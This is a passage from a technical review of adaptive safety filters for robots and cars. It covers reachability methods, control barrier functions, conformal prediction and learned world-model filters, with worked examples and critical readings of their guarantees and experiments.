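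Their theorem guarantees that the estimated safety margin never exceeds the true one if the true parameter is among the values simulated. For a continuous quantity such as mass, the program can only try a sample of values, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. The guarantee also covers only a fixed number of steps, because the simulated path does not have to end in an invariant set. The check took 0.10 to 0.25 seconds per step, during which a real arm, unlike a simulated one, would keep moving.

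### Refining an almost-safe value function

Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, keep the grid but reuse the old value function. Most of it is usually still nearly right after a change, so their program starts from it and corrects it while the robot moves. The old function can come from an earlier calculation, a neural network or a rough guess.

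The simplest version applies the usual update rule to the old function. If the values converge, the resulting safe set is valid, but until then the set may grow to include unsafe states. A more careful version first only lets values fall, so the set shrinks until the recovery policy can keep the robot inside it. Then it lets values rise again, and the set expands without losing this property. Tonkens and colleagues prove that, after a change for the worse, the set of states wrongly classified as safe never grows from one round to the next. A third version, HJ-Patch, saves time by recalculating only points near the edge of the set, but it can't expand the set.

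They tested the method on real robots that followed simple controllers with no obstacle avoidance. In one test, someone knocked a block into the path of a wheeled robot, which backed away and found another route. In another, a small quadrotor had to fly past an obstacle that had been hidden behind another one. It succeeded in all ten trials, and its value function converged again in under two seconds. A control version that received no information about the obstacle crashed in all ten.

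The team also repeated the fan test in a more demanding form. The quadrotor had to fly through a narrow passage where a fan blew it sideways. With updates it got through in nine of ten trials, and without them it hit an obstacle every time. Fisac's quadrotor had stayed out of the wind, but this one flew through it because its program had a bound on the wind's strength. The team had measured the bounds for different fan speeds beforehand and simulated the wind sensor. The experiment shows that the program can quickly use a correct new disturbance bound, but it does not show whether a drone could find such a bound by itself.

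### If the change is faster than the update

In a simulation by Tonkens and colleagues, a wheeled robot could detect obstacles only within range of its lidar. Recomputing the safe set from scratch took too long, and the robot collided. The simplest refinement method was fast enough on a GPU but too slow on a CPU. HJ-Patch ran on the CPU and avoided collisions in nine out of ten runs. In the tenth, two successive updates reached the safety filter late, which may explain the crash.

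On the real robots, the filter corrected the motors 50 times a second, but a new value function arrived only two to five times a second, so each one was used for 10 to 25 corrections. If the function needs two seconds to settle, a drone flying at 1 m/s covers two metres in that time. The shrinking phase does not protect a robot that is already in the part of the old set that has become unsafe. Tonkens and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which the car on snow also had when its corrected safe set excluded it. They suggest steering towards the nearest state that is still safe, but give no guarantee that the robot can reach it. Their method is meant for surroundings that change occasionally and then stay the same for a while.

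Designers can avoid the delay by preparing many safe sets in advance. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) proposes computing one set for each value of a parameter and having the robot select the right one. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single neural network trained to represent such a family of sets for a car with eight state variables, for friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0. In tests on a full-size car, a professional driver deliberately tried to leave the marked lane, and the safety filter kept the car's centre of gravity inside the lane in every session. These tests are evidence that the method works, but they don't prove it safe, because the network only approximates the true sets.

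Selecting the right set still requires an estimate of the friction coefficient. In simulation, an error of 0.1 in the coefficient did no harm. With a true value of 0.92, an error of 0.2 made the car leave the track in about 40 per cent of runs, and an error of 0.3 in about 90 per cent. The standard estimators in Ojala's friction experiment were off by nearly that much on average. Sahin and colleagues tested the real car only with errors of up to 0.12, on dry pavement. The packed snow of the braking example, with a coefficient of 0.3, would be outside the family.

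Underestimating the friction was dangerous too. The filter uses the friction value to choose its corrections as well as to compute the safe set. A low estimate makes the safe set smaller, which by itself should only slow the car, but a correction calculated for a slippery road can take a car with better grip off the track. On more slippery surfaces, overestimating was much worse than underestimating. With a true coefficient of 0.72, assuming 0.92 led to violations in 73 per cent of runs, and assuming 0.52 led to violations in 17 per cent.

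### Using disagreement between models as the bound

All these methods need a disturbance bound or a range of parameters, and for some machines the designers have no good equations to start from. In *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024) learn the whole transition model from data with an *ensemble* of five neural networks trained for the same task. They use the average of the networks' predictions as the model and three standard deviations of the differences between the predictions as the disturbance bound. The bound is therefore wide in states where the predictions differ widely. It also grows with the size of the robot's action if the networks predict different effects for that action. The program then solves the usual game with this bound.

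The team tested the method on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, which carried a load and had to stay within a rectangle while moving forward at constant speed. The training data came from 120 drives of about five seconds each with random steering. A safe set based only on the average prediction was too large, and the robot left the rectangle from both starting points tested. From two nearby points inside the set that allowed for disagreement among the ensemble's predictions, it stayed within the rectangle. The robot also left the rectangle when the safe set came from a standard textbook model of a car, which ignored the load. The team made only a handful of runs and computed the sets before driving. A robot could in principle retrain the ensemble and repeat the calculation as it collects data, but this model has four variables, which is about the limit for fast recomputation.

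In a pendulum simulation, Wang and colleagues also tried conformal prediction, which gave them one error bound for all states. With 300 training samples, the states with the worst predictions made this bound so wide that the safe set was empty. The ensemble's bound varied from state to state and left a usable safe set that lay entirely within the true one. But the ensemble's bound has no guarantee of its own, and Wang and colleagues concede that disagreement between the networks may not match the real errors. Networks trained on the same drives can all make the same mistake, and if the load shifts afterwards, their predictions will still agree but will describe the robot as it was before the shift.

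### Enlarging the set on data from calm air

A similar problem can arise with Gaussian processes, even though their uncertainty increases away from the data, because the program also has to fit the maximum uncertainty to the data. Suppose the quadrotor has flown only in calm air high in the room, where the disturbances were around 0.3 m/s². The fitted maximum may then also be about 0.3 m/s², which makes the 95 per cent bound roughly ±0.6 m/s² even near the floor, compared with the designers' original bound of ±1.5 m/s².

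With the narrower bound, the formula for V gives a stopping distance of 1.02 metres for a fall at 3 m/s. If a fan near the floor pushes the quadrotor down at 1.5 m/s², the quadrotor needs 1.29 metres to stop, so it would start its recovery too late and hit the floor at about 1.4 m/s. Before the update, the same filter would have started the recovery in time.

In the second flight by Fisac and colleagues, a monitor limited this risk by detecting that the enlarged set was unreliable while the quadrotor still had room to turn back. This works if the disturbance increases gradually on the way to the dangerous region, as it did there. It does not work at a sharp edge, such as the boundary of a jet of air, where there is no gradual increase to detect beforehand. Designers could also prevent the program from narrowing the bound in places the robot has not visited, although this would make the safe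 set smaller there.

Old data can cause the same problem after a change. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding the time of each measurement as an input to the Gaussian process, so that older measurements count for less. The bound then widens again in places the robot has not visited recently, and the safe set shrinks until the robot returns to take new measurements.

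## Filters that work out how the dynamics have changed

A robot can often detect a change in its dynamics because its movements stop matching its model's predictions. Several safety filters compare the last few movements with those predictions, estimate the new dynamics, and check each proposed action against the estimate. These filters don't need anyone to measure the wind or friction, but the robot has to stay safe until they detect the change.

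*Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2023) presents an early example, SafeDPA. One neural network condenses the robot's recent states and actions into a few numbers that describe the surroundings. A second network uses these numbers to predict the next state, and a filter with a control barrier function checks the prediction. The team trained the networks on simulated data, then adjusted them with 0.1 per cent as much real data.

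Xiao and colleagues tested SafeDPA on a model car that had to drive round an obstacle, sometimes dragging a cardboard box or a chair that had not appeared in training. The car stayed safe in 90 per cent of runs with the box, all runs with the chair and 75 per cent with nothing attached. Without the real data, these figures fell to 70, 45 and 34 per cent. The theorem behind SafeDPA guarantees no violations if the prediction errors stay within known limits, so in the failed runs the errors were probably larger than the filter allowed for. Xiao and colleagues concede that such limits are hard to determine for neural networks.

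### Describing the dynamics with a few numbers

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* deals with robots operating under friction, mass or gravity that differs from training. It models the problem as a *hidden-parameter decision process*, which has the usual states, actions and rewards, a cost of 1 for every step that violates a constraint, and a transition model that depends on a parameter φ. Each episode has its own φ, which the robot cannot observe.

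The program infers the dynamics with a *function encoder*. Before deployment, neural networks learn a small number of basic patterns of motion, g₁ to g_k, from recordings made under many values of φ. The program then describes any new dynamics as a weighted sum of these patterns:

next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a).

It picks the weights that best fit the robot's recent movements. This is a quick least-squares calculation, and the networks need no retraining.

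In a simplified example with two patterns, a cart's speed changes at each step by b₁ times the throttle plus b₂ times the speed. At full throttle (1) from rest, the cart gains 0.5 m/s, so b₁ is 0.5. At full throttle and a speed of 2 m/s, it gains only 0.3 m/s, so b₂ is −0.1. The program can now predict that the cart will lose 0.4 m/s in one step if it coasts at 4 m/s, although it has no data on the cart coasting. In the full method, the learned policy also receives the weights as an input, so it can adapt its behaviour.

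The shield then works as follows:

1. If the robot is further from every hazard than a preset distance, the learned policy acts without a check.
2. Otherwise the program draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each.
3. It takes the predicted distance to the nearest hazard and subtracts the required distance and 2Γ. Γ is a bound on the prediction error, which conformal prediction sets from recent errors. It counts twice because the predictions of both the robot's position and the hazard's may be wrong.
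4. The robot takes one of the actions with the highest positive results. If no result is positive, it takes the action with the highest one.

Γ grows as the predictions get worse, which makes the shield more conservative. The forecast usually covers only one or two steps, because errors accumulate over longer horizons. The shield has no recovery policy or invariant set, so a heavy robot could pass the check while moving too fast to stop before the hazard.

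### A bound on the average number of violations

The theorem for this shield limits the long-run share of steps with a violation to at most

δ + ε(1 − δ),

where δ is the probability that the prediction error exceeds Γ, and ε is the share of steps at which no action passes the check. The team set δ to 2 per cent. If a safe action always exists, the bound is 2 per cent, or 20 violations in 1,000 steps. If no action passes at 5 per cent of the steps, it rises to 6.9 per cent.

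The bound doesn't restrict when the violations happen. All 20 could come in a row, just after the robot moves onto a new surface. That may be acceptable for a cleaning robot that brushes against furniture, but the bound would also allow a car to hit a pedestrian once in 1,000 steps.

The team tested the method on two simulated robots in four tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark: reaching a goal, pressing a button, pushing an object and driving in circles within a boundary. During training, they multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. In the final tests, most factors lay between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and three of the tasks had two extra hazards. The full method also included a training penalty that discourages actions with high long-term costs. The six rival methods received the true parameters as inputs, yet the team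 reports that the full method best balanced reward and safety in the unfamiliar conditions.

The detailed training figures are more mixed. RCPO, a rival method that subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward, violated a constraint in 0.6 to 2.5 per cent of steps, depending on the task. The team ran the full method with four different numbers of candidate actions, giving 32 comparisons with RCPO. The full method had fewer violations in 19 of them and more in 13, and many of the differences are smaller than the spread between training runs. It helped most when added to PPO-Lag in one of the circle tasks, where violations fell from 13.4 per cent of steps to between 2.0 and 4.3 per cent. In one of the goal tasks, violations rose slightly. More candidate actions did not reliably make the robot safer, which the team attributes to the random choice of candidates and to large prediction errors.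 The shield and the added penalty together increased running time by 5 to 45 per cent.

These tests also leave out the hardest moment, when the dynamics change during an episode. The parameters stay fixed throughout each episode, and for the first 100 steps the program only collects prediction errors without applying the conformal bound. The robot therefore always has time to learn the dynamics before the bound takes effect. If a motor weakened halfway through an episode, the weights could for a while describe a mixture of the old and the new motor.

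### Parameter sets that can only shrink

Control engineers, by contrast, have usually used *robust adaptive* methods, which start with a controller that is safe for every parameter value within known bounds and relax it as data narrow the range, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Recursive Estimation in Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (2023) explains. The forerunner of these methods, the adaptive control barrier function of *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019), could keep a system safe when its parameters were unknown, but it was very restrictive because it never let the system move closer to the edge of its safe set. For example, a car following a lorry could maintain or increase its safety margin but never reduce it.

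Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, let the system approach the edge up to a buffer. For a single unknown parameter, the buffer is

e²/(2γ),

where e is the largest possible error in the estimate and γ is the speed at which the controller adapts. Very fast adaptation causes problems of its own, so they recommend reducing e instead. Halving e cuts the buffer to a quarter. To do this, the program works out which parameter values could explain each new measurement and keeps only those that could explain all the measurements so far. Lopez and colleagues prove that the uncertainty never grows and that the system stays safe as the set of possible values shrinks. A later method, by Cohen, Belta and Tron (2022), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*, shrinks the set in the same way and also covers parameters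 that alter how strongly the controls act.

The proof by Lopez and colleagues assumes that the true value lies in the initial set and stays constant. Suppose the wind can push a drone sideways with an acceleration anywhere between −2 and 2 m/s², and each measurement is accurate to within 0.3. A reading of 0.2 narrows the range to between −0.1 and 0.5. If the acceleration then rises to 1.5, a reading of 1.5 allows only values from 1.2 to 1.8. The two ranges don't overlap, which at least shows that something has changed.

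A smaller change is harder to notice. If the wind rises to 0.7 and the drone measures it exactly, the new range runs from 0.4 to 1.0 and overlaps with the old one between 0.4 and 0.5. The program now treats a false value as almost certain, so the filter reduces its buffer. A later reading may reveal the error, but the drone could be close to an obstacle by then. AL-Sunni and colleagues criticise the standard method because the set contracts with every measurement and does not expand again after a change.

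### A proof for every candidate model

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the range of parameter values with a list of complete models. Each model consists of equations of motion, a controller and a computer-checked proof that the controller is safe if the equations are right. The software derives two checks from each proof and runs them during operation. One tests whether the model permits an action, and the other tests whether the robot's last movement agrees with the model. The robot may take only actions that every model still on the list permits, and the software deletes a model as soon as a movement contradicts it.

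The engineers can start from one model and have software produce the others. The software can, for example, add a disturbance to the equations, adjust the controller to match and repair the proof.

Each deletion removes restrictions, so an active version of the method selects, where possible, actions that all the remaining models permit and whose results will distinguish between them. An example is testing the car's brakes on the snowy road long before reaching the lorry. If such an action exists in every state for every wrong model, the probability that a wrong model stays on the list tends to zero.

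In a simulation of adaptive cruise control, an unknown factor distorted the car's acceleration relative to the vehicle ahead. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no violations and 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method that used a single model. The factor stayed constant within each episode, and the theorem holds only if the list contains an accurate model from the start.

A change midway would also defeat this method, because the program might already have deleted the model that is now correct. Fulton and Platzer partly solve this by restoring the full list of models between subtasks, for example after a car has crossed a junction and before it reaches a pedestrian crossing. This works if the designers know in advance when conditions may change and the car ends each subtask in a state that is safe under every model on the list.

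### Scoring candidates on a short window

AL-Sunni and colleagues' look-back adaptive filter, LBA-CBF, needs no such schedule. It stores a bank of candidate models, each with a different combination of values for quantities such as wind, drag and load. At every control step, each candidate predicts the latest movement from the state just before it. The filter adds up each candidate's squared errors over the last W movements and keeps every candidate whose total is within a tolerance η of the lowest. It then chooses the action closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy the barrier condition under every candidate it has kept.

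With η = 0, the filter relies only on the best-fitting candidate, but with a very large η it keeps the whole bank and becomes a worst-case filter. The program never permanently deletes a candidate, so one that fitted badly can return as soon as the old movements have dropped out of the window.

A longer window reduces errors from noise but delays the response to a change. Suppose a bank has two candidates, one that assumes calm air and one that assumes a sideways push of 1 m/s². The drone takes 50 readings a second, each with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1 m/s². Ignoring noise, the windy candidate fits better once more than half of the readings in the window date from after the wind started. In steady conditions, averaging over a longer window makes it less likely that noise will cause the wrong candidate to fit better.

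| Window W | Delay after the wind starts | Distance covered at 2 m/s | Chance of the wrong candidate in steady conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 4 cm | 31% |
| 5 | 0.06 s | 12 cm | 13% |
| 25 | 0.26 s | 52 cm | 0.6% |
| 51 | 0.52 s | 104 cm | 0.02% |

A tolerance above zero helps in both respects, because the filter can keep both candidates while the evidence is unclear, but it cannot remove the delay completely. When the wind starts, a window of five readings contains only calm air. Without noise, the calm candidate's total is 0 and the windy one's is 5, so the filter includes the windy candidate at that moment only if η is at least 5. With that tolerance, it would include both candidates all the time. To be safe from the first instant, the filter therefore has to allow for the wind on calm days as well.

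The safety theorem has the same gap. It requires the filter to keep a candidate at least as conservative about safety as the true dynamics at every step. AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that a large enough η exists, but the only value they can certify without knowing the true dynamics keeps the entire bank. They chose η by experiment. The theorem also assumes that some action always satisfies all the conditions, and that a change in the dynamics does not by itself break one of them. A car that drove from dry asphalt onto snow 40 metres behind the lorry would break this kind of assumption.

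### Wind, a cut rope and slippery tyres

AL-Sunni and colleagues simulated a drone flying past five pairs of obstacles, and gave the program 11,341 candidates and a window of five readings, or 0.1 seconds. The drone reached the goal safely from all 26 starting positions, as it did with a reference filter that was given the true wind and load. With a robust adaptive filter, it succeeded from 23 but made wide detours, and the filter intervened about nine times as much. With each of two other adaptive filters, it succeeded from 16.

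The short window explains only part of this advantage. The other three filters treated every discrepancy as an additional force, while LBA-CBF's bank also included different loads, which change the effect of the thrust. When the team tried smaller banks, adding the load reduced the prediction errors, and adding most other quantities after that made little difference. Raising the tolerance η from 0 to 0.05 kept the drone farther from obstacles, increasing its typical closest distance from 16.7 to 26.7 centimetres.

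The team also flew a small real quadrotor with 250,000 candidates for the wind and a window of three readings. With a filter that used a fixed model, the quadrotor hovered beside an obstacle in a fan's wind for about 8 seconds before crashing into the obstacle. With LBA-CBF, it hovered more than twice as long without a violation. On flights past the obstacle, it kept its distance in all eight runs with LBA-CBF and in two of eight with the fixed model. With only eight runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 31 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. In a third test, the quadrotor carried a swinging weight on a rope and stayed safe even when the team cut the rope in flight.

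A miniature racing car used the same kind of bank to find the friction of its tyres. It completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones, but with a fixed model it crashed on both. On the real machines, the team compared LBA-CBF only with fixed models, so the evidence that it beats other adaptive filters comes from the simulation.

### When recent movements reveal too little

The wind pushes a hovering quadrotor all the time, and the racing car's tyres slipped often, so a few readings were enough in these tests. A car that brakes gently provides no such data, because candidates with friction coefficients of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 all predict the same movement. With a tolerance above zero, LBA-CBF would keep all three, and the car would drive on dry roads as if they were snowy. One hard braking manoeuvre on dry asphalt would rule out snow, but with a window of 0.1 seconds the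 program would discard that data almost immediately. With η = 0, the setting on both real machines, the filter's choice among the three candidates would depend on slight measurement errors.

A filter therefore needs a longer memory to estimate friction than to estimate wind, or it needs deliberate experiments like those of Fulton and Platzer. With a longer memory, the estimate may again be wrong for the road ahead, because it relies on hard braking that happened earlier in the drive and the car may since have reached snow.

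### When no candidate is close to the truth

All these methods also assume that the designers have anticipated the change to some extent. Fulton and Platzer's method requires one of the listed models to be accurate. The function encoder can describe only dynamics that its learned patterns can approximate. LBA-CBF needs only a sufficiently pessimistic candidate, so designers can include extreme cases such as ice. But which candidate is pessimistic depends on the situation. A wind from the left is the worse case for an obstacle on the right, so the bank needs extremes in every direction.

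If the assumption fails, the filter may give no warning. LBA-CBF ranks its candidates against each other, so one always comes first, however badly it predicts. A runtime monitor could raise an alarm when even the lowest total error is large. In Fulton and Platzer's basic algorithm, the list of models becomes empty if the robot's movements contradict all of them. As written, the algorithm would then lift all restrictions, because any action is trivially "permitted by every model on the list" when the list is empty. The theorem excludes this case by assuming an accurate model, but anyone who builds such a system should make an empty list trigger a fallback.

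### Staying safe until the change is discovered

Even a perfect bank leaves some delay. Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas (2022), in *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees*, studied a different sudden change, in which an attacker takes over some of a machine's motors. They point out that if the alarm goes off only at the edge of the safe set, any delay in the response leads to a violation. Their program therefore starts checking further inside. It uses successive measurements to estimate how fast the machine is approaching the edge, and raises the alarm if the approach is too fast, without first identifying the cause. The basic version of the alarm can go off needlessly, but they prove that it misses no attack that could push the machine out of the set. For recovery, they assume that the controls the attacker cannot reach are strong enough to keep the machine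 safe.

The buffer has to be at least as wide as the distance the machine covers before it responds. For a drone that flies at 2 m/s and needs 0.26 seconds to recognise the wind, this is 52 centimetres, plus any distance the wind pushes it in that time. A buffer of that width around every obstacle would close the 84-centimetre gaps in AL-Sunni's simulated course. Lower speeds allow smaller buffers. So do shorter delays, which is the main argument for a short window.

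*Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) derives a buffer for machines whose adaptive controller makes them follow a known reference model. The filter keeps the reference model safe and adds a buffer that bounds how far the real machine can deviate from it while the controller is still adapting.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tries to act before the change. The program condenses recent movements into a description of current conditions and forecasts how far this description will shift in the near future. It compares the forecast shift A with a capacity C, which comes from shifts after which the agent recovered quickly enough in training. If A/C is above 1, the shield lowers the risk it accepts:

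accepted risk = normal limit − λ(A/C − 1),

where λ sets how strongly the shield reacts. With a normal limit of 0.5, λ = 0.2 and a forecast shift one and a half times the capacity, the accepted risk falls to 0.4. In a simulation of cars merging into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness kept changing, the method mainly reduced violations in the short periods around each change.

This suits changes that give early signs, such as traffic that gradually gets denser. It also assumes that the agent will recover as quickly as it did in training. If a change comes without warning, like the cut rope, the program has nothing to base a forecast on, and the drone depends on the buffer it already had.

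## Safety filters built on learned world models

A safety filter for a drone or a car can work with a few measured quantities, such as position and speed. Nobody can write down such a list for Jenga, a game in which players pull wooden blocks out of a tower and place them on top. Whether the tower falls depends on how the blocks lean and rub against each other, which a robot has to estimate mainly from camera images. Some robots therefore use a *world model*, a neural network that compresses the images into a short internal description, the *latent state*, and predicts how each action will change it.

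Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built such a model for a robot arm that plays Jenga. Two colour images from its cameras contain 393,216 numbers, and the latent state has 1,536. The model has three main parts. An encoder combines the latest images with the previous prediction to produce the latent state z. A predictor takes z and an action and outputs the next latent state. A classifier, trained on labelled recordings, outputs a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure, such as a collapsed tower, has occurred. The program can also simulate a whole run without new images by feeding predictions back into the predictor, a process researchers call *imagination*.

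Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy showed how to compute a safety filter inside such a model in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025). The rule is the one from reachability, without the opponent:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z)}.

Computing V on a grid over 1,536 variables is impossible, so reinforcement learning is used to approximate V and a recovery policy from runs simulated by the world model. During operation, the filter allows a proposed action if V for the predicted result stays above a small threshold. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a version that steers a real humanoid robot around obstacles.

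The safe set, the recovery policy and the runtime check all depend on the same learned model, so one error in that model can invalidate all three.

### Imagined escapes from danger

Seo and colleagues show a typical mistake using a simulated car that has to avoid two forbidden areas. For one of these areas, the training recordings contained no run in which the car entered it. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the car drive in.

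The jump happens because the predictor tends to output latent states like those in its training data, even when the action leads somewhere new. Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar is therefore a poor test. In one comparison, a detector that examined only the latent state classified safe and unsafe states with 77 per cent accuracy (averaged over the two groups), while one that also examined the action reached 92 per cent.

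### Uncertainty as a hazard to avoid

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, treats a very uncertain prediction as if it were a failure. Its designers prepare it in four steps:

1. They train an ensemble of small networks, five for Jenga, to predict the next latent state. Each network outputs an estimate and a spread.
2. They compute the uncertainty u from the disagreement between the networks. If all five predict the same wide range of results, the outcome is random but the networks agree about it, and u is low. If they predict five different results, they probably lack data, and u is high.
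3. They choose a threshold ε for u from recorded runs.
4. They replace the margin ℓ(z) with min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}, where κ is a positive constant, and compute V and the recovery policy from this new margin.

The new margin is negative wherever u exceeds ε, so the recovery policy learns to avoid poorly known situations as well as known failures. Because V is the lowest margin along the imagined path, a path with a very uncertain step counts as a failure even if the car then jumps to safety.

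Conformal prediction sets the threshold ε. For each of 30 recorded Jenga runs, the team found the level of u that only a tenth of the steps exceeded. They set ε to the 28th smallest of these levels. In a new run from the same source, there should be at least a 90 per cent chance that at least 90 per cent of the steps stay below ε. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't limit how many dangerous situations the filter misses, because the designers have no examples of dangers they haven't thought of.

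The filter's performance depends heavily on the threshold ε. In a simulated test with a car, it detected 95 per cent of the unsafe states, but only 43 per cent when the team raised ε by 0.3.

### The Jenga experiment

For the Jenga model, Seo and colleagues collected 720 runs, of which 480 were successes, 90 were failures and 150 were random movements that did not touch the tower. A person then controlled the arm remotely while the filter checked each command. The filter allowed the careful tilting and pulling that the game requires but corrected erratic movements that could have toppled the tower.

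To compare UNISafe with a filter that ignored uncertainty, the team replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed again in 8 per cent of the replays with UNISafe and 82 per cent with the other filter. UNISafe changed 19 per cent of the commands, while the other filter changed 8 per cent, even though the team had given it a stricter threshold to make the comparison fair.

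This is strong evidence that the filter can prevent collapses of the tower it was trained on. But all 50 runs had ended badly, so the replays could not show how often the filter interferes with good moves. A simulated task, in which an arm pulls out the middle of three blocks, gives some idea of how much it interferes. UNISafe reduced failures from 41 to 20 per cent of runs, while the filter that ignored uncertainty reduced them to 30 per cent. But UNISafe intervened in 38 per cent of steps, compared with 7 per cent for the other filter, and 8 per cent of its runs ended in neither success nor failure.

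The benefit also depends on how sparse the training data are. In another test, the training set for a simulated car consisted of 1,000 expert runs that avoided all danger, plus a varying number of random runs. Without random runs, the filter that ignored uncertainty was no better than guessing, while UNISafe was 84 per cent accurate. With 1,000 random runs, both were 97 per cent accurate.

If even the recovery policy's action has uncertainty above ε, an extended version of UNISafe halts the robot and requests human help. It halted when the scene changed drastically but continued when only the colour of the target block changed. Halting is suitable for a robot arm beside a standing tower, but not for a drone in the air.

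### A slippery patch that looks familiar

UNISafe's uncertainty depends on the latent state and the action, so it can fail to rise after a change that alters neither. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved one and a half times as fast. UNISafe's networks had plenty of data on the car's positions and steering commands, all from before the change. Their disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and the car hit an obstacle.

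As with the worn motor, a filter can detect such a change only by comparing its predictions with what happens next.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Ordinary conformal prediction loses its guarantee when the dynamics change, because new cases no longer resemble the recorded ones. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a variant that adjusts its bound after every prediction.

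The program chooses each bound so that a share α_t of the past errors would have exceeded it. A smaller α_t therefore means a wider bound. After each step, the program updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss),

where α is the miss rate the designers will accept, λ is the speed of adjustment, and "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and every other step raises it by 0.01. The two effects balance when one step in five is a miss. If α_t falls to zero, the bound becomes infinite and a miss is impossible.

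Whatever the data look like, the miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(Tλ),

where α₁ is the starting value. If α₁ is also 0.2, this is 17/T. After 100 steps, the miss rate could still be 37 per cent, and after 1,000 steps it is at most 21.7 per cent.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee because it holds only on average over the stream of data. Suppose a robot arm makes 15 decisions a second and passes close to a vase for one second during a 1,000-step run. The theorem allows 217 misses, which can include all 15 steps beside the vase. Such a streak is more likely after a calm period. If the predictions get steadily better for 80 steps, α_t can rise from 0.2 to 1, and the bound shrinks. If the errors then start to grow, there can be up to 25 misses in a row before the bound becomes infinite.

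A bound can meet the target miss rate and still be useless. For example, a bound that is infinite on four steps out of five and zero on the fifth has a miss rate of 20 per cent, but it contains no information about the robot.

### Adjusting the filter's threshold

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter called ACoFi. Before each action, the filter's value function predicts how safe the result will be. After the next image, the program computes an updated value and records how much the prediction overestimated safety. Adaptive conformal inference uses these records to set a safety margin, which is added to the filter's threshold, so the recovery policy takes over earlier after a series of optimistic predictions.

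In a simulated driving task with fixed and movable obstacles, a filter with a fixed threshold had 140 unsafe steps in 1,000. ACoFi, which adapts the threshold, had 36 with α = 0.2. Both filters reduced the number of goals reached per run from 5.9 to about 1.2, so adapting the threshold improved safety without further reducing task performance.

But Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the learned value function rated it unsafe, so the count may miss real collisions if that function is wrong. They call the guarantee "soft" and note that it does not certify the recovery policy, which is only the safest one according to the learned function.

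In Cao and Bansal's slippery car example, ACoFi compared two outputs of a value function trained only on the old dynamics. Both outputs were wrong in the same way in the slippery zone, so the recorded error stayed at zero for several steps. The threshold therefore did not rise, and the car crashed.

### Planning for the worst state within the error

Cao and Bansal measure the world model's error directly. At each step, their filter does the following:

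1. It computes the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new image.
2. It uses adaptive conformal inference to turn the distances so far into a radius for the next step.
3. It predicts the result of the proposed action and searches within this radius for the latent state with the lowest V.
4. If this lowest V is at or below the threshold, the recovery policy acts.

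Suppose the predicted state has a V of 0.5, the threshold is 0.15, and V falls by 0.2 for each unit of distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 1, the lowest V is 0.3 and the action passes, but increasing the radius to 2 lowers that value to 0.1 and the robot retreats. In the slippery zone, the distance rose sharply as soon as the car entered, the radius grew, and the recovery policy steered the car away in time.

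The radius has an upper limit, q_max, because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to any possible scene. The designers set q_max from recorded runs, and the filter uses it as the radius until it has data.

The theorem combines two limits. An error can exceed the radius because it is larger than the adaptive bound or because it is larger than q_max. Adaptive conformal inference limits the share of steps with an error above the adaptive bound to α + 17/T, with the settings used here. The recorded runs limit the share above q_max to α_traj, with probability at least 1 − α_cal. The total is therefore at most

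α + α_traj + 17/T

with that probability. For a simulated arm, Cao and Bansal chose values that give 30 per cent plus 17/T, with 95 per cent probability. For a real arm, the limit was 45 per cent plus 17/T, with only 75 per cent probability. That is a very loose promise, and it concerns distances between latent states, not accidents. The case for the method rests on the experiments.

The real arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team replayed 20 successful and 20 failed runs with each of four filters in each of three conditions, 480 runs in all. In familiar conditions, every filter rescued many of the failed runs. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, ACoFi and the unadjusted filter prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new method still rescued many. When the model received images that were two-thirds of a second old, the best of the other filters rescued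 half as many runs as the new one.

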